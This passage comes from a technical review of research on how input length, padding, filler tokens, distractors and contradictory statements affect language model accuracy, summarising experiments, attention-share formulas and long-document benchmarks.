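The content of the padding matters, since spaces did less harm than essays in every row. The distance between evidence and question also matters, at least on some tasks. Moving them together reduced Llama's loss on variable summation from 48 points to 20. But a loss of 7 to 20 points remained even when the padding was blank and the problem was in one piece at the end. These losses, shown in the last column, seem to be the study's best evidence that length itself has an effect. Llama's result on MMLU is odd because the loss was about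 20 points whatever the padding was and wherever it went.

Small differences in the table mean little because Du and colleagues ran every experiment only once. Mistral's score on the same unpadded GSM8K problems ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across the experiments. The curves are also uneven. For example, Llama lost 70 points on variable summation with masked padding at 26,250 tokens, but 50 at 30,000.

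Three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude, were tested with spaces between the evidence and the question. Their losses were mostly much smaller than those of Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o and Gemini got every summation right at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini lost 11.0 points on HumanEval at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000. On GSM8K it improved with padding, with the largest gain, 8.6 points, at 15,000 tokens. The recitation check was not run on the closed models because they sometimes refused to recite from long inputs, so the evidence for perfect retrieval comes only from Llama and Mistral.

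The Claude results need care. The model is labelled Claude 3.5 in the results table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text. Its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to return a usable option number. Its variable summation scores also match its HumanEval scores at all four lengths (90.2%, then losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points), which is almost certainly a copying error. The figures probably belong to HumanEval, because they correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of its 164 exercises, whereas every other summation score in the study is a whole percentage.

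### Reciting the evidence before solving

If length alone hurts performance, shortening the input should help even when the model can already find the evidence. Du and colleagues tested this using two model calls. In the first, the model copies out the relevant parts of the long input. The second is a fresh call that contains only the copied text and the question.

On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral solved 35.5% directly and 66.7% with the two calls. It solved 70.6% without padding, so the two calls recovered most of the loss. GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, where it had to pick out the relevant documents itself. Its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4%, on inputs of 32,000 tokens. It gained nothing on the easier task at 128,000 tokens.

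Shorter input explains only part of this. Mistral also improved from 70.6% to 76.2% on problems that had no padding to remove, so restating the problem seems to help by itself. The procedure also depends on a good first step, because the second call can't use a passage that the model left out of the first. Du and colleagues excluded the open models from the RULER comparison because those models' failed retrieval lowered the scores.

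### What masking measures

The masked condition looks like the cleanest test of length, since the padding cannot distract or take attention. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that it measures something else. (This is not the Liu of *Lost in the Middle*.)

Liu first repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then added a control that Du and colleagues lacked, testing the same padding at the same positions once masked and once visible. This test used a simple lookup task in which a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" appeared somewhere in the input, and the model had to complete the code at the end. The padding was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

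With 32,000 tokens of visible padding, Qwen2.5 1.5B got 96% to 99% of the codes right, depending on the type of padding. With the padding masked, it got 48% to 54%. For random numbers, the difference was 46 points. The statement was equally far from the question in both versions, so distance cannot explain the failure. But the masked version had a long stretch of empty positions, which ordinary training text does not contain. The lower accuracy with masking is therefore at least partly due to this unusual input, and treating it as the effect of length would be a mistake.

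This is a good objection to one of the columns in the table above, but it leaves the others standing. When Du and colleagues put visible spaces before an intact problem, there was no gap in the positions and accuracy still fell. Liu's answer to that is a small experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, at 4,096 tokens:

| Padding | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
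| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Visible spaces | 36.0% |

Spaces did far more harm than neutral text, though not at 2,048 tokens. Thousands of spaces in a row are also an unusual input for a model. On this reading, neither blank condition isolates the effect of length, and visible ordinary text is the better control.

The effect of ordinary text is less clear on problems that need reasoning. Liu did not test visible padding on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. On the same benchmark, 7,500 tokens of ordinary essay text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 1.6 points in Liu's shorter test on a different model. The finding that neutral padding does not harm lookup comes from a single synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5 1.5B was tested up to 32,000 tokens with visible neutral padding. One of the five models, OLMo 2 1B, already dropped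 to 91% with neutral padding at 2,048 tokens. Masking did little harm to the smallest Qwen model, so models vary in how they react to gaps. Liu attributes most lookup failures to added text that contradicts the evidence, but concludes that length may still affect reasoning.

Irrelevant text can also do harm when it is short. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes tests with irrelevant prefixes of 1 to 300 tokens. The models' internal score for the correct answer fell as the prefix grew to about 50 tokens and then stopped falling. The harm was about the same when the irrelevant text came after the query or in the middle of it. If this holds for other tasks, comparing an unpadded problem with a single padded version will tend to confuse the effect of adding any irrelevant text with the effect of adding a lot, and a test needs several lengths to separate them.

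### Reasoning models stop checking sooner

All of these models are now old or small, and most of them answered with little or no written reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) ran a padding test on five newer models that reason at length before they answer. The test put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and the 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond.

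| Model | Olympiad accuracy, alone | Olympiad accuracy, padded | Change in reasoning length | GPQA accuracy, alone | GPQA accuracy, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
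| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% | 57.6% |

Every model's score on the olympiad problems fell, by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Retention ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, far better than for the small models in the earlier tests, even though the inputs were more than twice as long. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash's score did not fall, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by 20.7 points. The two models tested on programming problems, with a shorter input, lost only one or two points.

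More surprisingly, the models wrote shorter reasoning for the same olympiad problems when Shakespeare came first. Ranking the models by lost reasoning gives exactly the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy. A correlation across five models can't prove much, but Rodionov and colleagues also checked which parts of the reasoning got shorter. In Qwen3-32B, padding shortened the reasoning up to the first candidate answer by only 12%, but it shortened everything after that, where the model would normally double-check, by 36%.

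They then took nearly finished reasoning from padded runs, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the same model write 64 new ones after different amounts of padding. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The last two conditions used the same prior reasoning and the same kind of padding, so the difference between them is hard to attribute to anything but the amount of added text. The objection about masks and blank spaces does not apply here, because the padding was visible English prose.

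Shorter reasoning is probably not the whole cause of the lower accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text added. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of padding shortened the model's reasoning by 29% and lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 3.1 points. After training, padding shortened the reasoning by only 2% but still lowered the score by 2.3 points. Prompting models to use maximum effort did not fix the problem either. With that instruction, gpt-oss-120b scored 61.8% on padded problems, slightly worse than without it.

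The type of text seems to matter less here than in the experiments with small models. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs changed the padded scores of two models by half a point or less. Padding had most of its effect on the harder problems, perhaps because easy ones rarely benefit from a second check. A model that has become less careful could therefore keep nearly all of its score on a padding test built on easy problems.

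### Padding that helps

In some experiments, extra tokens raise accuracy. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition math problems with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them, and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Placeholder Latin worked equally well. In reply to a reader, Greenblatt added that announcing the filler in the prompt without including any gave 45.8%, so the gain came from the tokens themselves rather than the suggestion of extra time.

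A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first. Tokens placed after the problem give it more positions to compute at, and each of these can attend to the whole problem and hold an intermediate result. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found direct signs of this in two large open models. On small systems of equations, meaningless filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and the researchers could read intermediate values from the model's internal states at the filler positions. When they copied those states from one problem into another, the model's answer changed in about a third of cases.

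Whether filler helps depends on its position. Brauer and colleagues saw no gain when the filler came before the question, where its tokens cannot attend to the question. Rodionov and colleagues also put their padding before the question, and Du and colleagues put spaces before the whole problem. The results are compatible, because the same tokens can be useless before a question but give the model room for computation after it.

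The amount of padding also matters. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted spaces, full stops and other characters just before the final "Answer:" in prompts to models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Small numbers of characters often helped, raising accuracy by up to 12.4 points in the smallest model. Beyond 1,024 characters, accuracy almost always fell into the twenties, about the same as guessing among four options. Jang and colleagues suspect that long runs of one character are too rare in training text for models to use them, which fits Liu's result with spaces. Opus 4.5 is less sensitive and still solved 50.2% of Greenblatt's competition problems with filler up to 3,000.

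The effect of filler varies a lot by model and task. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. On the competition problems, however, Gemini gained seven points from filler. Greenblatt found no significant change on either set for GPT-4 and several other models.

Repeating the problem is a more dependable way to use extra tokens, since the model can use the entire first copy when it processes each word of the second. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in 70 combinations of model and task without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition helped significantly in 47 and hurt in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops gave no improvement, so the gain in these tests came from the repeated content. When the models reasoned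 step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because models that reason step by step often begin by restating the problem.

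## Tests that fill the context with text resembling the answer

Padding tests mostly add text unrelated to the problem, but real long inputs often include text that resembles the answer. A folder of contracts may contain four drafts of the same clause, and a long chat may include a plan that the user later changed. Researchers therefore also test models with distractors, which resemble the evidence but do not answer the question, and with conflicts, which give a different answer to the same question.

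### How added text takes attention from the evidence

If the evidence is a single token with the score $s^*$, and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, softmax gives the evidence an attention share of

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose that $N$ filler tokens all score 12 below the evidence. The evidence then gets $1/(1+Ne^{-12})$ of the attention. A rival token that scores as high as the evidence adds another 1 to the denominator. The last column of the table gives the margin over the filler that the evidence needs to get 90% of the attention when there is no rival.

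| Filler tokens | Share of the evidence | Share with one equal rival | Margin needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 9.1 |
| 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 16.0 |

In this example, filler has little effect at 1,000 tokens but takes most of the attention at a million, so a single rival, which halves the answer's share of attention in a short input, makes little difference at that length. The same model could therefore appear sensitive only to rivals in a test that stops at 32,000 tokens, but sensitive to length in a test at a million.

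The required margin rises by 0.69 each time the filler doubles. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove more generally that the evidence's margin has to grow with the logarithm of the input length to guarantee it a fixed share of attention whatever the other tokens are. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the distractors' scores as random draws from a normal distribution. The highest of $N$ such scores is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, or 3.7 for a thousand distractors and 5.3 for a million, and the evidence has to score at least as high. This is a minimum requirement, since it ignores the combined weight of the other distractors. Here too, $N$ is the number of serious competitors, which may be far smaller than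 the number of tokens.

Neither theorem predicts the length at which a particular model fails, because both describe a single attention operation and training can give a model wide margins. But a larger window doesn't widen those margins by itself. In the worst case, a model that goes from 128,000 tokens to a million must increase its margin by about 2.1 to keep the same share of attention.

### Statements that contradict the evidence

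In the lookup task about the secret code of the river, Liu also varied the content of the added text while keeping its length fixed. With neutral filler, four of the five models remained about 97% to 100% accurate. Liu then replaced the filler with statements in the same form as the evidence, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. With these statements, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

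Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from added statements that gave a second code for the river, a conflict that arose because the nouns were random. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a conflict and 25% to 52% with at least one. Statements that shared only the form of the evidence hardly lowered accuracy. Liu could not check whether that holds for longer inputs, because every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict.

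These errors are hard to count as failures of the model, because if the text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks either as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. At 32,000 tokens, the inputs averaged about 50 conflicts, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, and the model did better than that.

The same problem affects an experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 50 other sentences, then replaced some of the others with copies that gave a different code. Accuracy over 15 trials was 100% with no such copy, 67% with one and 33% with two. Choosing at random among the codes would give 100%, 50% and 33%. When the other sentences gave something distinguishable from the secret code, such as a "backup code", the model made no errors.

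Both experiments show that contradictions in the input lead to wrong answers, and longer inputs probably contain more contradictions. The experiments are weak evidence on whether a model can choose correctly between conflicting statements when the text gives a reason to prefer one, such as a later date on one of the contracts.

### Attention share as a predictor of errors

Liu also measured how much attention to the evidence remained in longer inputs. For each model, Liu picked the eight attention heads (sets of queries, keys and values within a layer) that focused most on the evidence in a short input and averaged the share of their attention that went to it in longer ones. The loss in each trial was the logarithm of the ratio of the correct code's probability in the short input to its probability in the long one. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a median loss of 0.004 with random numbers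 as filler, a 0.4% fall in probability. With competing statements, the median loss was 4.76, which leaves less than 1% of the original probability.

Over 126,473 trials, the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Attention to the evidence can apparently fall by about half without visible effect, which may be why accuracy often stays flat over a long range before it falls.

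The comparison is somewhat biased against length as a predictor because the main analysis covered only a fourfold range, from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in inputs without conflicts, so much of its predictive power seems to come from separating inputs that contain a conflict from those that don't.

Liu describes the evidence as predictive, not causal, because Liu measured attention and loss in the same run and manipulated neither directly. An early layer might respond to the contradiction in a way that both spreads the model's attention and makes its answer less certain. Attention and loss would then be correlated even if attention had no effect on the answer. Settling this requires an experiment that changes the attention and measures whether accuracy changes too.

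In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a model on contexts filled with text resembling the answer. They trained the model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and return the number of the one that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. At that size, the model chose the right document for only 0.2% of web search questions, though some individual attention heads still ranked it first more often than that.

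They then multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens every margin, and restricted some layers to a selection of the documents. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model of the same size. This is good evidence that dilution caused much of the failure in this model. However, the largest collection had about 40 times as many documents as the collections used in training, so a general-purpose model trained on long inputs may lose less accuracy.

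Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tried a cruder fix in *The First Drop of Ink*. They divided all of Llama 3.1 8B's attention scores by 0.9 to sharpen its focus, but accuracy fell. They suspect this disrupted the model because it had been trained without the change. Bansal and colleagues instead briefly trained a model's query weights on each input before it answered. This raised Qwen3 4B's scores on parts of two long-document benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 points, although training on a text could help in ways other than widening margins.

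### *Context Rot*: 18 models

*Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, is the broadest study of how the surrounding text affects a model. It covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. The three researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if customers select relevant text instead of filling a large window. They published their code, which makes the results easier to check.

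In the first experiment, Hong and colleagues varied how closely the needle matched the question. They wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured each needle's similarity to its question with embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The better models handled even loosely matching needles in short inputs, but as the input grew, accuracy fell faster on those needles than on close matches. This follows from the attention formula if a looser match means a lower score, because the evidence then starts with a smaller margin.

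For the second experiment, they added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the needle was to write every week. The four distractors were:

- advice from a college professor
- the classmate's worst advice
- advice from a classmate in high school
- advice from the college classmate that the author no longer thinks is the best

A careful reader can reject all four distractors, so this is a fairer test than one with conflicts that can't be resolved. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm increased as the input got longer. GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that the text contained no answer. Both count as errors here, but the second is usually less harmful to a user.

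Hong and colleagues also changed the haystack. All 18 models did better when its sentences were shuffled than when its essays were left coherent. The researchers had expected a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts an argument, and they do not explain the result. Matching the needle's subject to the haystack's made the needle harder to find among Paul Graham's essays but made little difference among scientific papers.

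A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations from a benchmark called LongMemEval. The models received either the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved results on both versions but did not eliminate the gap. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting tomatoes, although it gave both. The experiment shows a practical drawback of sending the entire history, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full version also contains distractors and requires the model to find the relevant parts.

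In the last experiment, the models had to copy a word repeated 25 to 10,000 times with one different word somewhere in the sequence, such as a single "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Copies became less accurate as the sequence grew. Some models produced random text, and Claude Opus 4 refused 2.9% of the tasks, sometimes citing copyright. This is the weakest evidence here for an effect of input length, because the output grows with the input, so the task is not the same at each length.

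### Distractors at a fixed length

Gao and colleagues varied length and distractors separately, on models as large as Qwen3-Next-80B. They used four sets of questions that Wikipedia can answer, and surrounded the passage containing the answer with a few repeated remarks about grass and sky, random Wikipedia passages, or related passages that a keyword search returned for the question. GPT-4o mini checked that the related passages did not contain the answer, so they are distractors, not conflicts. The table shows the 80B model's accuracy at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

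| Questions | Repeated filler | Random passages | Related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 93.0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 91.5% | 88.0% → 77.5% |
| TriviaQA | 99.5% → 99.5% | 98.0% → 98.0% | 93.5% → 87.0% |
| PopQA | 97.5% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 97.5% | 96.0% → 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | 88.5% → 90.0% | 85.0% → 69.0% | 81.5% → 69.0% |

Length made no clear difference when the context was padded with repeated filler, but the model lost 6.5 to 16 points when it was padded with related passages. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts, random passages lowered the score as much as related ones at 128,000 tokens.

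The last column does not isolate the effect of length, because an input that is 32 times as long also contains 32 times as many related passages. A better comparison holds the number of related passages at about 30. An input of 4,000 tokens has that many when it consists entirely of related passages, and an input of 128,000 tokens has that many when they make up 3% of it and the rest is repeated filler. From the shorter input to the longer one, the 80B model's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.0% on Natural Questions, from 96.0% to 94.5% on PopQA and from 81.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA, and rose from 93.5% to 95.0% on TriviaQA. The average loss of 2 points could be noise, with 200 questions per result. For this model, the number of related passages apparently matters much more than the number of tokens, which agrees with Liu.

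Smaller models can behave differently, and Qwen2.5 7B loses 21 to 28 points in the same comparison. Gao and colleagues also shortened inputs for that model and Llama 3.1 8B from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, and accuracy improved about equally whether they removed related passages or random ones. Liu's conclusion that added length does little harm therefore doesn't hold for every model and task.

The first few distractors do the most damage. At 128,000 tokens, replacing 10% of the repeated filler with related passages caused 22% to 67% of the 80B model's total loss, depending on the questions. If every distractor did equal harm, that share would be 10%. Attention measurements in Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. In the heads that locate evidence, the right passage's attention score was about 7 to 10 higher than the filler's but only 2 to 3 higher than that of related passages. Related passages scored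 5.8 higher than filler on average, so a token in a related passage gets as much attention as about 340 filler tokens ($e^{5.83}\approx340$). When related passages are 10% of the added text, they already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to it, so adding more changes comparatively little. Removing most of the distractors from an input may therefore not help much.

An experiment on two much smaller models is consistent with this. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) placed the right passage among 19 related ones, and the accuracy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model, fell from 52.5% to 24.5%. When they replaced 15 of the 19 with less related passages of the same length, accuracy rose only to 30.5%.

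Stronger models seem to resist distractors better. Ghaffari and colleagues gave 300 short records about characters from fantasy novels, roughly 20,000 tokens, to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and asked for a fact from one of them. Both models always answered correctly when the other records were about unrelated objects. When all the records had the same form, as in a list of which character owns which castle, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop, 4 errors in 36 answers, was statistically significant. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, so the 36 answers may not be representative.

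Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested models on whole documents of 10 to 40 pages. They asked 270 questions, each about one document, and added four other documents that were either on the same topic or on unrelated topics but of similar length. GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the right document alone, 74.8% with unrelated documents added and 70.7% with related ones. Grok 4.3 scored 70.7% with unrelated documents and 68.2% with related ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with related documents. Only GPT-5 mini's difference was statistically significant, and only after Luo and colleagues pooled these results with those for two added documents. The GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 differences are in the same direction as those in the other tests, but at about four points or less they are small compared with the losses of older models.

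*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that the kind of added text made no reliable difference. The models were given descriptions of scientific papers with their references and asked, for example, whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. Tran and Saparov then added computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia articles or further papers. The length of the chain mattered far more than the kind of text added. With chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions and mostly answered "no". The result for added text doesn't contradict the other studies, because every problem already had plenty of competing text before any was added, with dead ends and a separate group of papers in the same format.

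## Questions on real long documents: separating length from difficulty

Questions about real documents are closer to ordinary use than planted facts or padded puzzles, but a low score on them is harder to interpret. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions on documents of up to 2,303 pages, and the best system scored 44.0%. Two models with million-token windows that read the input in one pass scored 4 to 7 points lower. These scores alone don't show how much of the failure is due to length.

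Synthetic tests avoid that problem but can mislead in another way. In a needle test, the model only has to find one fact in one place, however long the text is. To work out which of a company's divisions grew fastest over five years, it has to find many figures throughout a report and then do some arithmetic.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well needle scores predict performance on other tasks with long inputs, such as summarising and answering questions about books. It tested 59 models at up to 128,000 tokens and compared the rankings of 35 of them. The plain needle test had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the other tasks, and RULER's overall score had 0.75, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. The needle test did poorly partly because most models scored close to either 100% or zero, which makes the models within each group hard to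 rank.

Some HELMET scores also change with length because the task changes. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score for ranking search results by relevance fell from 86.9 to 50.0, while its score on questions about books and film scripts rose from 41.8 to 59.3. Ranking became harder because the longer inputs contained more search results. The questions became easier because Yen and colleagues had cut the books to fit, so longer inputs included more of each book.

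### Scope, dispersion and reasoning depth

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) distinguishes two sources of difficulty: scope, or how much information a task needs, and dispersion, or how hard that information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document has a large scope, because it requires the whole text, but low dispersion.

Qin and colleagues turned these ideas into formulas. Suppose a document has $L$ tokens, of which $S$ are evidence, and the stretch from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last is $H$ tokens long. Then

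$$\text{scope}=\frac{S}{L},\qquad \text{dispersion}=\frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

so dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.

In a document of 100,000 tokens with two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, scope is 1,000/100,000, or 0.01, wherever the passages are. Dispersion is 1,500/99,000, or about 0.015, if 1,500 tokens separate the passages, and about 0.70 if 69,500 tokens do. It doesn't depend on how the evidence is arranged between the first and last passages, so nine passages on the first page and one on the last can have the same dispersion as ten spread evenly.

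Qin and colleagues added a third property, reasoning depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. One of their examples asks whether the film *Bichunmoo* or *Musa* came out first. Looking up the two years counts as one level, since neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing them is the second, so the question has a depth of two. The depth would be the same with ten films.

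### What LURCH found

Their benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions from 17 existing collections, on material such as financial reports, novels, scientific articles, computer code and chat histories. The inputs range from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with a median of 103,000. Qin and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the document. Where a collection didn't mark the evidence, they had one model search for it and kept the question only if another model answered correctly three times from that evidence alone. The median scope was 0.66%, or about 680 tokens in an input of median length.

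GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B each answered every question three times with the full input. They did well, with an average score of about 85%. Qin and colleagues then fitted a regression,

$$\mathbb{E}[y]=\sigma\Big(\alpha_t+\alpha_m+\sum_{k}\beta_k x_k\Big)$$

where $y$ is the score, $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_m$ adjust for the collection and the model. The $x_k$ are length, scope, dispersion and depth on a logarithmic scale. Each $\beta_k$ describes how the score changes with one of these when the other three stay the same.

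In the table, "low" and "high" are the 25th and 75th percentiles within a collection, and all changes are in percentage points. The last two columns come from versions of the regression that let the effect of length vary with the other property.

| Property | Score change, low to high | 95% interval | Change with added length, property low | Change with added length, property high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
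| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | | |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −1.16 | −1.82 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −1.13 | −2.01 |

At a given length, models scored lower on questions that needed more evidence, more scattered evidence or more steps. Scope and depth were about as strongly associated with the score as length was. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on questions with a larger scope.

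Qin and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply with length when evidence is scattered and stays relatively stable when it is localised. The direction seems right, since the loss is 0.88 points larger for scattered evidence, with an interval of 0.32 to 1.45. Gemini's accuracy even rose slightly with length when the evidence was close together. But "sharply" is a strong word for a loss of 2 points. The corresponding difference for reasoning depth could be due to chance.

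The losses may be small because documents in the same collection have similar lengths. Only 34% of the questions could double in length and stay within their collection's range, so the table describes modest increases, not a jump from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

The properties also predict little about individual questions, so differences in difficulty between questions evidently come mostly from other factors. In a regression that already included the collection and the model, adding length reduced prediction error by less than 0.1%, and adding the other three properties reduced it by a further 0.58%.

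### What a regression on existing questions can't establish

Qin and colleagues call these results associations. They kept each question with its original document, so no question appears at two lengths. A longer document may contain more passages that resemble the answer, and LURCH doesn't measure these passages. The tests that varied distractors at a fixed length suggest that such passages can harm performance more than the extra tokens do.

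The regression's estimate for length probably overstates how much padding alone would lower scores. Padding lowers a document's scope because it adds length without adding evidence. The regression holds scope fixed, so it compares a shorter document with a longer one that has proportionally more evidence, and more evidence goes with lower scores.

The estimate for depth, by contrast, is probably too weak. Two models worked out the reasoning steps independently and agreed on the depth of only 65.6% of the questions. Random errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is.

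Controlled experiments on dispersion have produced conflicting results. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave small models 18 documents, two of which held the evidence. Moving these two apart within the same third of the input typically changed accuracy by 3 points or less. Which third they were in mattered more. Ministral 8B scored 29.7% with both at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle and 21.5% with one in each, which is close to its score for the worse position. Scattered evidence may therefore be harder to use because at least one piece is likely to be in a bad position, even if distance itself does no harm.

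However, the two documents were never more than five places apart in that part of the experiment. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024), code-completion scores varied by 20% to 30% as the relevant pieces went from adjacent to evenly spread. *DocScope* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on real documents when the evidence pages are far apart, but that result is also only a correlation.

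### Harder tasks at the same length

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, kept the input at about 128,000 tokens and changed the task. In the basic version, the model gets a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and has to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In an easier version, the strings are longer and the model has to find five in a row that each match a given letter pattern. The table shows accuracy over 100 lists with the models' reasoning set to high.

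| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match letter patterns | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| Find the five strings in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the five, with eight scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the five, with eight decoys near the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

(Opus gave no wrong answers on the letter patterns. All of its misses were refusals.)

 

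The third row uses the same lists and correct answers as the second, and only the question differs. It no longer gives the length of the run, so the model has to rule out a longer run anywhere in the list. This change lowered Opus's score from 97% to 23%.

Each decoy is a run of five strings in sorted order except that two are swapped. Scattering eight decoys over the list brought all three models' scores close to zero, but placing eight near the answer did not lower scores. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted strings stands out and narrows the search. They also tried shorter strings, so that 60,000 fit in the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% in this test, which used a higher output limit than the table.

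Random strings probably exaggerate the effect of decoys. When the tests used words from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, scattered decoys lowered Opus's accuracy from 61% to 49%, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 36% and Gemini's rose from 6% to 11%.

### How far output limits explain the failures

A model that reaches its output limit before finishing its answer can appear unable to process its input. When Verma raised Qwen3-8B's output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on short school mathematics problems, its score rose from 51.6% to 93.2%.

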